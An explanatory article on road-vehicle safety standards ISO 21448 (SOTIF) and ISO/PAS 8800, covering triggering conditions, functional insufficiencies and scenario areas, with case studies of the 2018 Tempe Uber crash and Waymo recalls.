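# Triggering conditions in SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800: how road-vehicle standards handle the failures of machine learning

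## What are SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800, and why were they written?

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is a branch of road-vehicle safety that deals with cars acting dangerously even though nothing in them has broken. For example, a camera may fail to pick out a pedestrian against low sun, or the designers of a braking function may never have thought about trailers. The main document on the subject is ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in June 2022. In December 2024, ISO added ISO/PAS 8800, which covers vehicle components that use artificial intelligence. The older ISO 26262 series covers electrical and electronic faults.

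ISO (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is either an insufficiency of specification (the requirements are missing, incomplete or wrong for a situation the car encounters) or a performance insufficiency (a technical limit of a sensor, an algorithm or an actuator). The term "unreasonable risk" comes from the ISO 26262 vocabulary, which defines it as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts. SOTIF therefore doesn't require zero risk, and somebody has to decide how much is tolerable.

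### What ISO 26262 leaves open

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, which identifies vehicle-level hazards and the corresponding safety goals. They then take measures against random hardware failures, such as a memory cell that flips, and systematic failures, such as a bug in every copy of the software. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on error models for automated driving, describes these hazards as the result of deviating from the specified behaviour.

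That only works if the specified behaviour is itself safe, and ISO says the older series assumes it is. In one of ISO's examples, a car is travelling on a highway when its automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. A mechanic would find no dead sensor or corrupted memory. The classifier ran as its developers built it, but it was not accurate enough to classify that sign correctly. A driver following too closely could still hit the car from behind.

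ISO's list of causes includes a function's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly, a lack of robustness when sensor inputs or the environment vary, and unexpected behaviour from a decision-making algorithm. ISO adds that these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning. A programmer can check code against a rule such as braking at a set distance, but nobody can specify, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like. Developers therefore train a pedestrian detector on examples, which makes "deviation from the specification" a much less useful test of safety.

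*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) says that incomplete requirements and technical limitations of the system generally lie beyond ISO 26262. The boundary is a bit blurred, since ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults. ISO keeps them separate because they need different measures. This seems fair, as a stricter code review will not help a camera see through fog. But it makes the split a division of labour more than a claim about two kinds of event, and ISO accepts that engineers may use both standards when they work out the requirements for one system.

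### Scenario, operational design domain and learned component

Whether a detector's limits matter depends on where and when the car drives, so engineers need a vocabulary for situations. In ISO's terms, a scene is a snapshot of the road, the weather and light, the people and objects, and the relations among them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes connected by actions and events, together with the goals and values of the driving function (a goal might be to stay between the lane markings). Suppose a car is following a delivery van down a wet street at dusk. The van swerves around a fallen tree, and the car, which can now see the tree for the first time, has 50 metres to stop. A photograph of the tree would show a scene, but only the scenario includes what makes the situation difficult, which is that the tree comes into view late and the car is closing in on it. ISO also notes that a complete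 scene exists only in simulation; on the road, the car has a partial and possibly wrong picture from its sensors.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function. ISO explains that "designed" here means "specified". The conditions can concern place, time, environment and the car itself, such as its speed or computing capability. A motorway assistant's domain might be divided highways in daylight, without snow, at up to 130 km/h. The domain determines how well a component has to perform. *STEAM & MoSAFE* gives the example of an object detector whose range is inadequate for the target domain. The same detector might be adequate in a car park.

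*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that a defined domain also limits what a safety analysis has to consider. Developers can reduce the analysis by narrowing the domain, which is sensible as long as the car stays inside it. Drivers sometimes take it outside, so ISO counts such use as misuse, which developers still have to analyse.

A machine-learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, works through the example of a road-sign detector. Software first cleans up the camera image and may reject it if, for example, the light is too low. The component then puts a box around each object it finds and labels the contents, for example as a "stop sign". The results go into a database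 of nearby objects, along with data from other channels, and the car's decision software acts on that database. If the component misses a sign, detects one that isn't there or puts one in the wrong place, it may create a hazard. Hawkins assumes that other work covers hardware failures and faults in the computer that runs the detector. This leaves the errors that SOTIF covers, which the detector makes even when it is running properly.

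### How the standards divide the causes of harm

In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO maps the causes of hazardous events to the documents that cover them. In slightly condensed form:

| Source | Cause of the hazardous event | Documents that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Electrical and electronic faults | ISO 26262 |
| The system | Functional insufficiencies, including those of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 |
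| The system | Poor design of the human-machine interface, which leaves the user confused, overloaded or inattentive | ISO 21448; European Statement of Principles on human-machine interface |
| The system | The technology itself, such as eye damage from a lidar (laser scanner) beam | Specific standards, such as IEC 60825 |
| External | Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or other road participants | ISO 21448; ISO 26262 |
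| External | An attack that exploits security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| External | Active infrastructure, communication between vehicles, external systems | ISO 21448; ISO 20077; ISO 26262; IEC 61508 |
| External | Surroundings, such as other users, weather or electromagnetic interference | ISO 21448; ISO 26262; standards on electrical disturbance |

Several causes fall under more than one document. Rain, for example, can block a working camera's view, and it can also get into a connector and break it. Attacks are the only external cause not listed under ISO 21448. They are listed only under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard on vehicle cybersecurity. The intent of a person outside the car can therefore decide which document applies. Mud that hides part of a stop sign falls under ISO 21448, but a sticker designed to fool the classifier looks more like an attack, even if the weakness in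 the detector is the same.

ISO drew up this table two years before ISO/PAS 8800, which covers more than one of its rows. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the newer document tailors or extends ISO 26262 where an AI system malfunctions, and extends ISO 21448 where it has functional insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which is outside ISO 21448 because running an engine does not require awareness of the traffic. But it leaves hazard and risk analysis for the vehicle to the older standards, and applies once engineers have safety requirements to assign to an AI component.

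According to ISO, AI has too many applications, and the state of the art changes too quickly, for ISO/PAS 8800 to set detailed requirements for the process or the product. The document therefore concentrates on principles for an assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that a particular system is acceptably safe. Each project has to build its own argument. The document deals mainly with machine learning, but does not go into the details of any one method, such as deep neural networks. It covers the interactions between the vehicle and AI elements outside it, but not the development of those elements.

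### What ISO 21448 includes and excludes

ISO 21448 applies to functions for which proper situational awareness is essential to safety and which get that awareness from complex sensors and processing algorithms. Emergency intervention systems are the type case, along with levels 1 to 5 on the scale of driving automation, which runs from driver assistance to a car that drives itself without a limited domain. The scope also takes in remote operators, and back offices whose messages can affect the vehicle's decisions, when they can lead to safety hazards. ISO leaves out:

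- faults that the ISO 26262 series covers;
- cybersecurity threats;
- hazards that come directly from the system technology, such as the lidar beam in the table;
- electric shock, fire, smoke, toxicity and similar hazards, unless the intended functionality directly causes them;
- deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which ISO calls feature abuse.

ISO also does not intend the standard for existing functions with well-trusted verification methods, such as airbags and dynamic stability control. The standard excludes mopeds too.

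SOTIF does cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. Misuse means use in a way that the manufacturer or service provider did not intend, and ISO mentions overconfidence in the system as one source of it. Direct misuse can contribute to the car's hazardous behaviour. For example, a driver switches on a highway function in a city, and the car does not react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse does not change the car's behaviour but makes the outcome worse. For example, the driver of a hands-free highway assistant, who should be watching the road, falls asleep and cannot correct the car's mistake, or a passenger unbuckles a seat belt and is injured more severely in a crash.

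ISO classes sleeping at the wheel as misuse whether or not a monitoring camera detects it, and using a highway function in the city as misuse whether or not the car could have prevented it. A manufacturer therefore cannot address such misuse just by warning against it in the user manual.

The line between foreseeable misuse and feature abuse is harder to draw. For example, a driver might hang a weight on the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands. This is easy to foresee, but ISO excludes intentional alterations to the system's operation from foreseeable misuse, so it probably counts as feature abuse. A careful manufacturer would still want to know how the car responds.

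### History and legal standing

ISO's first document on SOTIF was ISO/PAS 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, dated January 2019 in the GlobalSpec standards catalogue. It defined SOTIF in terms of both functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. The 2022 edition defines SOTIF by functional insufficiencies alone and treats direct misuse as one of the conditions that may trigger them. ISO also extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, revised the definitions to clarify its model of how hazards arise, and added a clause on what happens after customers start using the function.

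PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a format ISO uses when a market urgently needs guidance. Consensus within a working group, or within an outside organisation, is enough to publish one. A PAS lasts at most six years, after which ISO converts it into an International Standard or withdraws it. The first SOTIF document was a PAS and became an International Standard after about three and a half years. ISO held the vote on the final draft of ISO/PAS 8800 between 21 August and 16 October 2024 and published the document on 13 December, so it must convert or withdraw it by December 2030. Despite the name, ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for the document.

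Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 is law, and companies need not follow them unless some other authority or a contract makes them binding. A regulator can refer to a standard, a car maker can write it into a contract with a supplier, and a court may treat it as evidence of what competent engineers do. On the cover of the ISO/PAS 8800 draft, ISO reminded reviewers that its drafts may become standards to which national regulations refer. The requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 use the word "shall", as Hawkins's list shows, but by themselves they bind only those who claim conformity.

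### Where revision stands

ISO is revising both documents. A second edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026 and will replace the 2022 edition. Its registered scope still repeats the 2022 text, including its exclusions, so there is no sign yet that the scope limits described above will change.

ISO/PAS 8800 is changing more. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, fourteen months after publication. ISO first planned a new PAS in two parts but dropped that plan, and the proposal for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* ended on 16 March. By then there was already a competing proposal for a series of full International Standards numbered ISO 8800. ISO registered the first two parts as projects on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain the definitions and concepts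 for the whole series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements that do not depend on the technology or the application, and leave room for later parts on specific methods such as machine learning.

The scope of the new series already replaces the 2024 document's "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements with just "AI errors". Registration is an early step, and the 2024 text remains current for now.

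Work on a technical report, ISO/AWI TR 25016, began on 2 June 2026. The German standards body DIN lists it as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. Technical reports provide information rather than requirements, so this one should give engineers worked examples without adding to what they must do to claim conformity.

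## What is a triggering condition, and how does it lead to harm?

A triggering condition is one of the "specific conditions of a scenario", as ISO puts it in the introduction to the 2022 standard, that can contribute to hazardous behaviour by activating a functional insufficiency. For example, low sun is a triggering condition if it keeps a camera-based detector from finding a pedestrian. The condition does not have to be rare or dangerous in itself. Drivers deal with low sun on clear evenings, and it leads to harm only if several other things go wrong afterwards.

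### The chain from condition to harm

In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Krzysztof Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo and Hiroshi Kuwajima of the parts maker DENSO go through ISO's cause-and-effect model in detail. To follow the steps, suppose a car with adaptive cruise control is approaching a stopped lorry:

1. The scenario contains the condition. It is raining, and the lorry has an oddly shaped load that hides its rear lights.
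2. The condition activates a functional insufficiency. The detector's success rate is too low for objects like this one in rain.
3. An element (a hardware part or software unit of the driving system) gives an inadequate output, known as an output insufficiency. The detector reports an empty lane.
4. The vehicle behaves hazardously. It does not brake.
5. Someone is exposed to that behaviour. On an empty road the same lack of braking would hurt nobody, but here there is a lorry ahead. ISO calls the combination a hazardous event.
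6. Nobody averts the outcome. The driver could still brake, or the lorry could pull away.
7. Someone suffers harm. In the ISO 26262 vocabulary this means physical injury to people, not damage to property.

The chain can break at any step, and whether it does often depends on timing. If the detector misses the lorry in one camera frame, the car may brake slightly late and compensate by braking harder, but if the misses last two seconds, the car may be too close to stop. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore add to ISO's model a description of which sequences of errors are hazardous. For a detector, this could be the total time it misses an obstacle during the approach, whether in one stretch or several. An error can also change form as it passes through the software. A missed object leads to a wrong prediction of what traffic will do, then to a bad plan, and finally to the car failing to brake.

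They also sort the conditions of a scenario by what each one does:

| | Affects whether hazardous behaviour leads to harm | Does not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Affects the system's input | Presence of an obstacle | Colour of the obstacle |
| Does not affect the input | Road friction (for a system that relies on a camera) | Can be ignored |

Triggering conditions can only come from the upper row, because a condition that never reaches the system's sensors, maps or messages cannot mislead it. But not everything in that row is a trigger. For example, an obstacle's colour may or may not be the reason the detector missed it. Road friction is never a trigger in this example, but it can turn a late stop into a collision. Rain can contribute in both ways, by degrading the image and by making the road slippery.

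### Where misuse enters

Direct misuse counts as a triggering condition, the first step toward harm. In the 2021 draft of the standard, ISO gave the example of a user who unintentionally blocks a sensor's view by opening a door. Another example is mode confusion, in which the driver thinks the function is on when it is off, so nobody is driving properly.

Indirect misuse, such as falling asleep at the wheel, enters at the sixth step, because it leaves nobody able to correct the car.

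The 2022 definition of a performance insufficiency, which Philip Koopman and William Widen reproduce in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, also covers a technical inability to prevent foreseeable indirect misuse, or to detect and mitigate it. If a monitoring camera cannot tell that a driver in sunglasses has fallen asleep, the camera has a performance insufficiency of its own, and the sunglasses are its triggering condition. Engineers therefore also have to analyse the small causal chain that can lie behind indirect misuse.

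Feature abuse, such as fooling the steering-wheel sensor with a fake hand, does not enter the chain at all.

### Why "condition" replaced "event"

ISO's 2019 specification used the term "triggering event", which ISO changed to "triggering condition" in the 2022 edition. ISO gives no specific reason in the foreword, but the likely one is that its 2021 draft defines an event as an "occurrence at a point in time", such as a traffic light turning green. Fog, low sun and worn lane markings last for minutes or years, and a car may drive into them long after they began. An engineer who searched only for events could overlook them, whereas "condition" covers both lasting states and sudden changes.

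The newer term also helps show that whether something is a trigger depends on the system. Low sun can blind a camera and leave a radar unaffected. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus. Its software tracked the front half of the bus and ignored the back half, so the car drove into the bus. The same bus would not have been a trigger for a system that tracked both halves.

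*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) compares three driving systems (Baidu's Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot) in the same simulated traffic. A script drove the car, so no system could change the situation by steering or braking. In one run, a cyclist quickly crossed the car's path. Apollo detected the bicycle only after it had crossed, while Autoware.Auto detected it as soon as it reached the crossroads. Apollo also overestimated the size of a vehicle ahead, which Autoware.Auto measured correctly. These errors occurred in good light and clear weather, so a triggering condition need not look difficult to a human driver.

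The experiment shows that a fast cyclist can be a triggering condition for one system and not for another, even when everything else in the scene is identical. It does not rank the three systems, because the simulated scene was an urban crossroads and their developers intended Apollo for city streets, Autoware.Auto for parking and openpilot for highways. Apollo also relied on lidar alone to detect objects in this set-up.

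### Combinations of harmless conditions

Conditions that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination. A detector may find people in dark clothing by day and people in light clothing at dusk, but miss a person in dark clothing at dusk. According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, the trigger for a missed object is always a combination, because it includes both the object and the weather or unusual appearance that hid it. ISO's definition of a performance insufficiency similarly allows for "one or more triggering conditions".

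The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Suppose an engineer lists twenty conditions, each either present or absent. They form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, and more than a million combinations in all. Testing each condition separately would take only twenty tests, but would miss every danger that arises only when two or more conditions occur together. Engineers therefore need systematic search methods, which a later section covers.

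### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), does not use SOTIF terms, and ISO 21448 covers series-production vehicles rather than prototypes. The model still fits the crash well, because the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car.

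To predict where an object would go, Uber's software used its class and its earlier positions. It expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. If it could not identify an object, it labelled it "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and started again. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected the woman:

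| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
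| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

The triggering condition was the combination of a person on foot, a bicycle beside her, and a path across several lanes where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB does not establish how much each part contributed. Darkness may also have contributed, since she became visible on the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, but most of the labels came from the lidar, which supplies its own light.

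This kind of crossing was familiar to Uber. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company trained its operators for people crossing outside crosswalks, and the operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

However, the software could not assign such a crossing to a pedestrian as a goal. This is an insufficiency of specification, because the code worked as intended but its designers had left out something that people do. The decision to discard an object's history each time its label changed is another, as are the rules for emergencies. If avoiding a collision required hard braking, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. Uber had added this delay to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. If braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision after that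 second, the system sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

The unstable labelling was a performance insufficiency, and it was so harmful because of the surrounding design. If the software had kept labelling the woman a pedestrian, it might have predicted her crossing from her measured speed, even without a crosswalk. Even while the label changed, it could have used her movement across the lanes if it had kept her earlier positions.

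The NTSB does not make clear which of the two kinds of insufficiency explains the wrong label. In the factual part of its report, it says the system never labelled her a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalking, which points to the specification. In the analysis, it attributes the wrong label to the difficulty of identifying objects, which points to performance.

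The car continued towards the pedestrian without emergency braking and hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator, whose job was to prevent such a collision, had been looking down for about five seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB calculates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time. The pedestrian did not avoid the car either, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

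In SOTIF terms, the operator's distraction resembles indirect misuse. Uber had good reason to foresee it, because the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

Some of the causes lie outside the chain:

- Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h). The simulation assumed ideal sensors.
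- In autumn 2017, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It rarely reviewed the videos of its operators.
- Uber's test division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.
- Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission to test, or to explain how they would manage the risks.

The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety management, the pedestrian's crossing and the state's weak oversight as contributing factors. An analysis of triggering conditions would put more weight on the software. I don't think either account is wrong, because they address different questions, but an engineer who used only the SOTIF chain could fix the classifier without changing anything at the company that tested it.

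### Which insufficiencies occur most

California requires companies that test automated cars to report disengagements, the moments when the automation gives up control or a human takes over. Fu and colleagues classified more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021 and found that insufficiencies caused about five times as many as faults did.

The reports were often vague, so the team also watched 32 road-test videos, just over ten hours of driving by systems from nine brands. They compared the road with the car's display, looking for discrepancies such as a traffic light missing from the screen. They found output insufficiencies in 71 driving scenarios and judged that 62 (87%) could have led to a collision or another hazardous situation if the driver had not intervened or other road users had behaved differently.

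They sorted what they saw into 16 types under four headings:

| Heading | Number of types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 8 | Missed object, ghost object, wrong label, wrong predicted path |
| Traffic rules | 2 | Misread sign, failure to give way |
| Motion plan | 3 | Unsafe path, plan that confuses other drivers |
| Operational design domain | 3 | Wrong judgement of weather, road or traffic |

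Problems with the world model and the motion plan were the most common in both the reports and the videos. The world model's share partly reflects how the team drew up the headings, since half of all the types fall under it. In the simulations described above, missed objects accounted for 23 of the 42 insufficiencies, but 17 of those came from openpilot, which was built for highways and was not driving on them.

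The five-to-one ratio deserves some caution. The team counted a disengagement as a fault only if the report clearly claimed one, which could understate the number of faults. Companies wrote the reports in different levels of detail, and some of the videos came from the developers themselves, who may have chosen drives that made their systems look good. A display may also leave out objects that the software has detected. The 87% depends on viewers imagining what would have happened without the driver. Most importantly, the figures cover disengagements rather than crashes, so they suggest which weaknesses most often interrupt automated driving, and those may not be the ones that injure people.

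Crash records bear more directly on that question, but they rarely identify an insufficiency. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. Some of those rear-end crashes may have followed unexpected braking by the automation, and inattentive drivers may have caused others, but the counts don't distinguish between these causes.

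These records can't be used to rank triggering conditions, either. Fu and colleagues classified outputs because they are visible from outside, and acknowledge that the trigger and origin of each insufficiency were hard to pinpoint.

### Can trigger and insufficiency be told apart?

ISO defines "performance insufficiency" and "triggering condition" in terms of each other. A performance insufficiency is a limitation that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it, and a triggering condition is whatever activates an insufficiency. In a note to the 2021 draft, ISO adds that functional insufficiencies lead to hazardous behaviour "by definition", and that engineers can call an insufficiency "potential" until they have established the link. Someone could object that the two terms explain nothing, because saying that a trigger activated an insufficiency would only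 mean that the car behaved dangerously without a fault.

I think this objection is too strong. Fragile glass is glass that breaks easily when struck, but the glass and the hammer are still separate things. A system's weakness and its triggering condition can be separated in the same way if engineers can change one and hold the other fixed, which they often can. Fu and colleagues kept the cyclist and changed the driving system. Uber did the same after the Tempe crash, when it simulated the scene with software from September 2018. The new version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time, though Uber had changed several things at once, so the result does not show which one mattered most. Engineers can also keep the detector and change the sun's angle to measure how often it misses people, before anyone has been hurt.

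The distinction is weaker for gaps in a specification. "The design leaves out people who cross away from crosswalks" and "a person crossed away from a crosswalk" describe the same gap, so engineers who identify one have also identified the other.

Limited computing power is also hard to classify. When Fu and colleagues overloaded their graphics processor, the system could drop a video frame and miss objects. They call the limited hardware a possible triggering condition. On Czarnecki and Kuwajima's account, it would be more natural to call the crowded junction the trigger and the slow computer the insufficiency. Both descriptions fit the evidence, but the first could lead an engineer to treat a design weakness as a traffic condition.

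The concept is hardest to apply to learned components. In Tempe, the label for the woman switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times in about a second while she kept walking. The sensor readings must have differed from moment to moment, but probably not in any way that an engineer would write into a scenario. Calling each set of readings its own triggering condition would just restate the failure. ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate causal model for errors of AI components, which a later section explains.

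A reasonable test of a trigger's description is whether it predicts failures in untested scenes. "Low sun behind a pedestrian" can pass this test, unlike a list of the frames that a detector got wrong.

Engineers can address a weakness by narrowing the car's operational design domain to keep it away from the trigger, or by improving the component. Uber did both after the crash: it changed the software and, when it resumed testing on public roads, kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). But a developer can only exclude conditions that someone can name and that the car or its operator can recognise in time.

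## What do the four scenario areas mean?

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by two questions: does the developer know of the scenario, and does it make the car behave hazardously? The answers give four areas, which ISO explains in Clause 4:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) uses the 2019 specification's labels, "safe" and "unsafe". The newer wording makes it clearer that the label depends on how the car responds. ISO defines hazardous scenarios as "scenarios causing hazardous behavior" (quoted in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, 2023). An icy bend belongs in area 1 if the car slows down enough, and a dry, sunny street belongs in area 2 if the car brakes hard for shadows.

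Developers have to evaluate the risk from area 2 and reduce it by changing the function. For area 3, they have to show through testing that the risk is low enough (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*). Area 4 needs no fixes, but nobody can tell whether a scenario belongs in area 3 or area 4 before it is discovered, so a search will find both kinds.

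### How a scenario changes area

Discovering a scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, or from area 4 to area 1. The car is not yet any safer, but its developers can now work on any hazard the scenario reveals.

Improving the system can move a scenario from area 2 to area 1. For example, engineers might add a radar, retrain a detector or correct a rule in the planning software.

Restriction limits where and when the car operates so that it does not encounter the scenario. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, used restrictions in two 2026 recalls. In the first, over cars driving into standing water, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it was still developing a remedy, according to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026). In the second, over construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the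 software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June, according to its filing with NHTSA (2026).

A restriction is usually quicker than a repair, but the hazard may return when the company lifts the restriction. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes. The cause may differ from the one in June. A restriction also does not end the analysis, because ISO's hazard identification explicitly extends beyond the operational design domain.

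ISO spreads these changes over nine clauses, which Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise one by one. In terms of the areas, they work roughly like this:

| Clause | Activity | Role in the four areas |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specification and design | Sets out what the function should do and where |
| 6 | Hazards and acceptance criteria | Settles which behaviour is hazardous and how much risk may remain |
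| 7 | Insufficiencies and triggering conditions | Discovery through analysis |
| 8 | Functional modification | Improvement and restriction |
| 9 | Verification and validation strategy | Plans the tests for known and unknown scenarios |
| 10 | Known scenarios | Checks whether the risk left in area 2 is acceptable |
| 11 | Unknown scenarios | Discovery through testing, and a judgement of the risk left in area 3 |
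| 12 | Evaluation before release | Reviews the evidence and recommends for or against release |
| 13 | Operation | Discovery in customers' hands |

Developers may go through the clauses many times, returning to Clause 5 after each modification under Clause 8 because the changed design may have weaknesses the old one lacked. Later sections cover the search methods and the statistics for area 3.

### A worked example

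Suppose a company runs driverless delivery cars in one city. Someone who knew everything about the cars and the city could fill in all of the table below, but the company could fill in only the first three rows.

| Scenario type | Area | Encounters per 1,000 hours | Chance of hazardous behaviour | Hazardous behaviours per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic ahead stops at a red light | 1 | 4,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.004 |
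| Pedestrian crosses in low sun | 2 | 50 | 1 in 500 | 0.1 |
| Door of a parked car opens | 2 | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Pipes stick out from the back of a trailer | 3 | 2 | 1 in 5 | 0.4 |
| Inflatable figure waves beside the road | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the number of encounters multiplied by the chance of hazardous behaviour. It adds up to 0.524, or about one hazardous behaviour every 1,900 hours. Area 3 contains one scenario type and about one in 2,000 encounters, but it accounts for 76% of the hazardous behaviour. Area 2 contains two types and accounts for 23%.

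Now suppose a test driver notices the trailer problem. The scenario moves to area 2, but the total stays at 0.524. If engineers then retrain the detector so that it fails once in 200 encounters rather than once in five, the trailers contribute 0.01 and the total falls to 0.134. Alternatively, the company could keep its cars away from building sites. If this avoids three-quarters of the trailers, they contribute 0.1 and the total is 0.224. The restriction helps less in this case, but the company could introduce it the same day.

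These figures count hazardous behaviour, but risk also depends on how bad the outcome is. If a failure with a pedestrian does ten times as much harm on average as any of the others, the pedestrian row has a weight of 1.0 against 0.4 for the trailers, and area 2 becomes the larger problem. Reichenbächer and colleagues likewise note that the size of an area in ISO's own diagram represents the number of scenarios, not their risk.

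The frequencies are also easy to get wrong. Suppose pedestrians cross in front of the cars 1,000 times per 1,000 hours and the sun is low for 5% of that time. Multiplying these gives the 50 encounters in the table. But if many people walk home from work just as the sun goes down, the real number is higher. ISO therefore requires developers who rely on a scenario being rare to consider whether it tends to occur together with the triggering condition.

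### What the diagram hides

A scenario is "known" or "unknown" to particular people. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes "known" as the knowledge one may have in advance about what will occur in operation. This knowledge differs between companies, so the trailer could be in area 3 for one developer and area 2 for a competitor that had already found it. It can also differ within a company, as it did between Uber's test operators and its software designers.

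The line between hazardous and not hazardous is also less clear than the diagram suggests. In the example, the car copes with a pedestrian in low sun 499 times out of 500, and it very occasionally fails at a red light. Calling the first scenario hazardous and the second not hazardous requires a threshold. Clause 6 lets developers drop a type of behaviour from the analysis if every hazard it creates is either generally controllable or harmless. Unintended emergency braking stays in the analysis because the driver behind may be unable to avoid a collision. But this rule does not determine how often a car must brake unnecessarily before a scenario counts as hazardous. A scenario can stay in area 2 when the car goes on sale if the remaining risk meets the target.

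The number of scenarios in an area also depends on how finely engineers divide them. They could split "pedestrian crosses in low sun" into twenty scenarios by the angle of the sun, and might find that only two lead to hazardous behaviour. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* notes that ISO gives no method or metric for the size of the hazardous set. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) also finds ambiguities in the terms "scenario", "hazardous behaviour" and "hazardous event". A developer's claim to have halved area 3 therefore means very little unless it is about risk.

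Retraining can also move scenarios in the wrong direction. A neural network uses many of the same internal numbers to recognise different objects, so training it on trailers can change how well it detects stopped cars. Suppose the retrained detector in the example handles trailers as planned, but its chance of failure at a red light rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. Red lights then contribute 0.4 hazardous behaviours per 1,000 hours, bringing the total to 0.53, slightly worse than before the repair. A test with 1,000 red lights would probably not reveal this, because the new detector would handle all of them correctly about nine times in ten.

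The red-light scenario has moved from area 1 to area 2, but the company's records still place it in area 1. The company knows about the scenario but not that it is now hazardous, so until someone tests it again, the practical effect is the same as if it were in area 3. This can also happen without a software change. ISO expects developers to reconsider the risk after release if, for example, traffic rules change.

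### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, near children getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably occurred before, partly because Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week.

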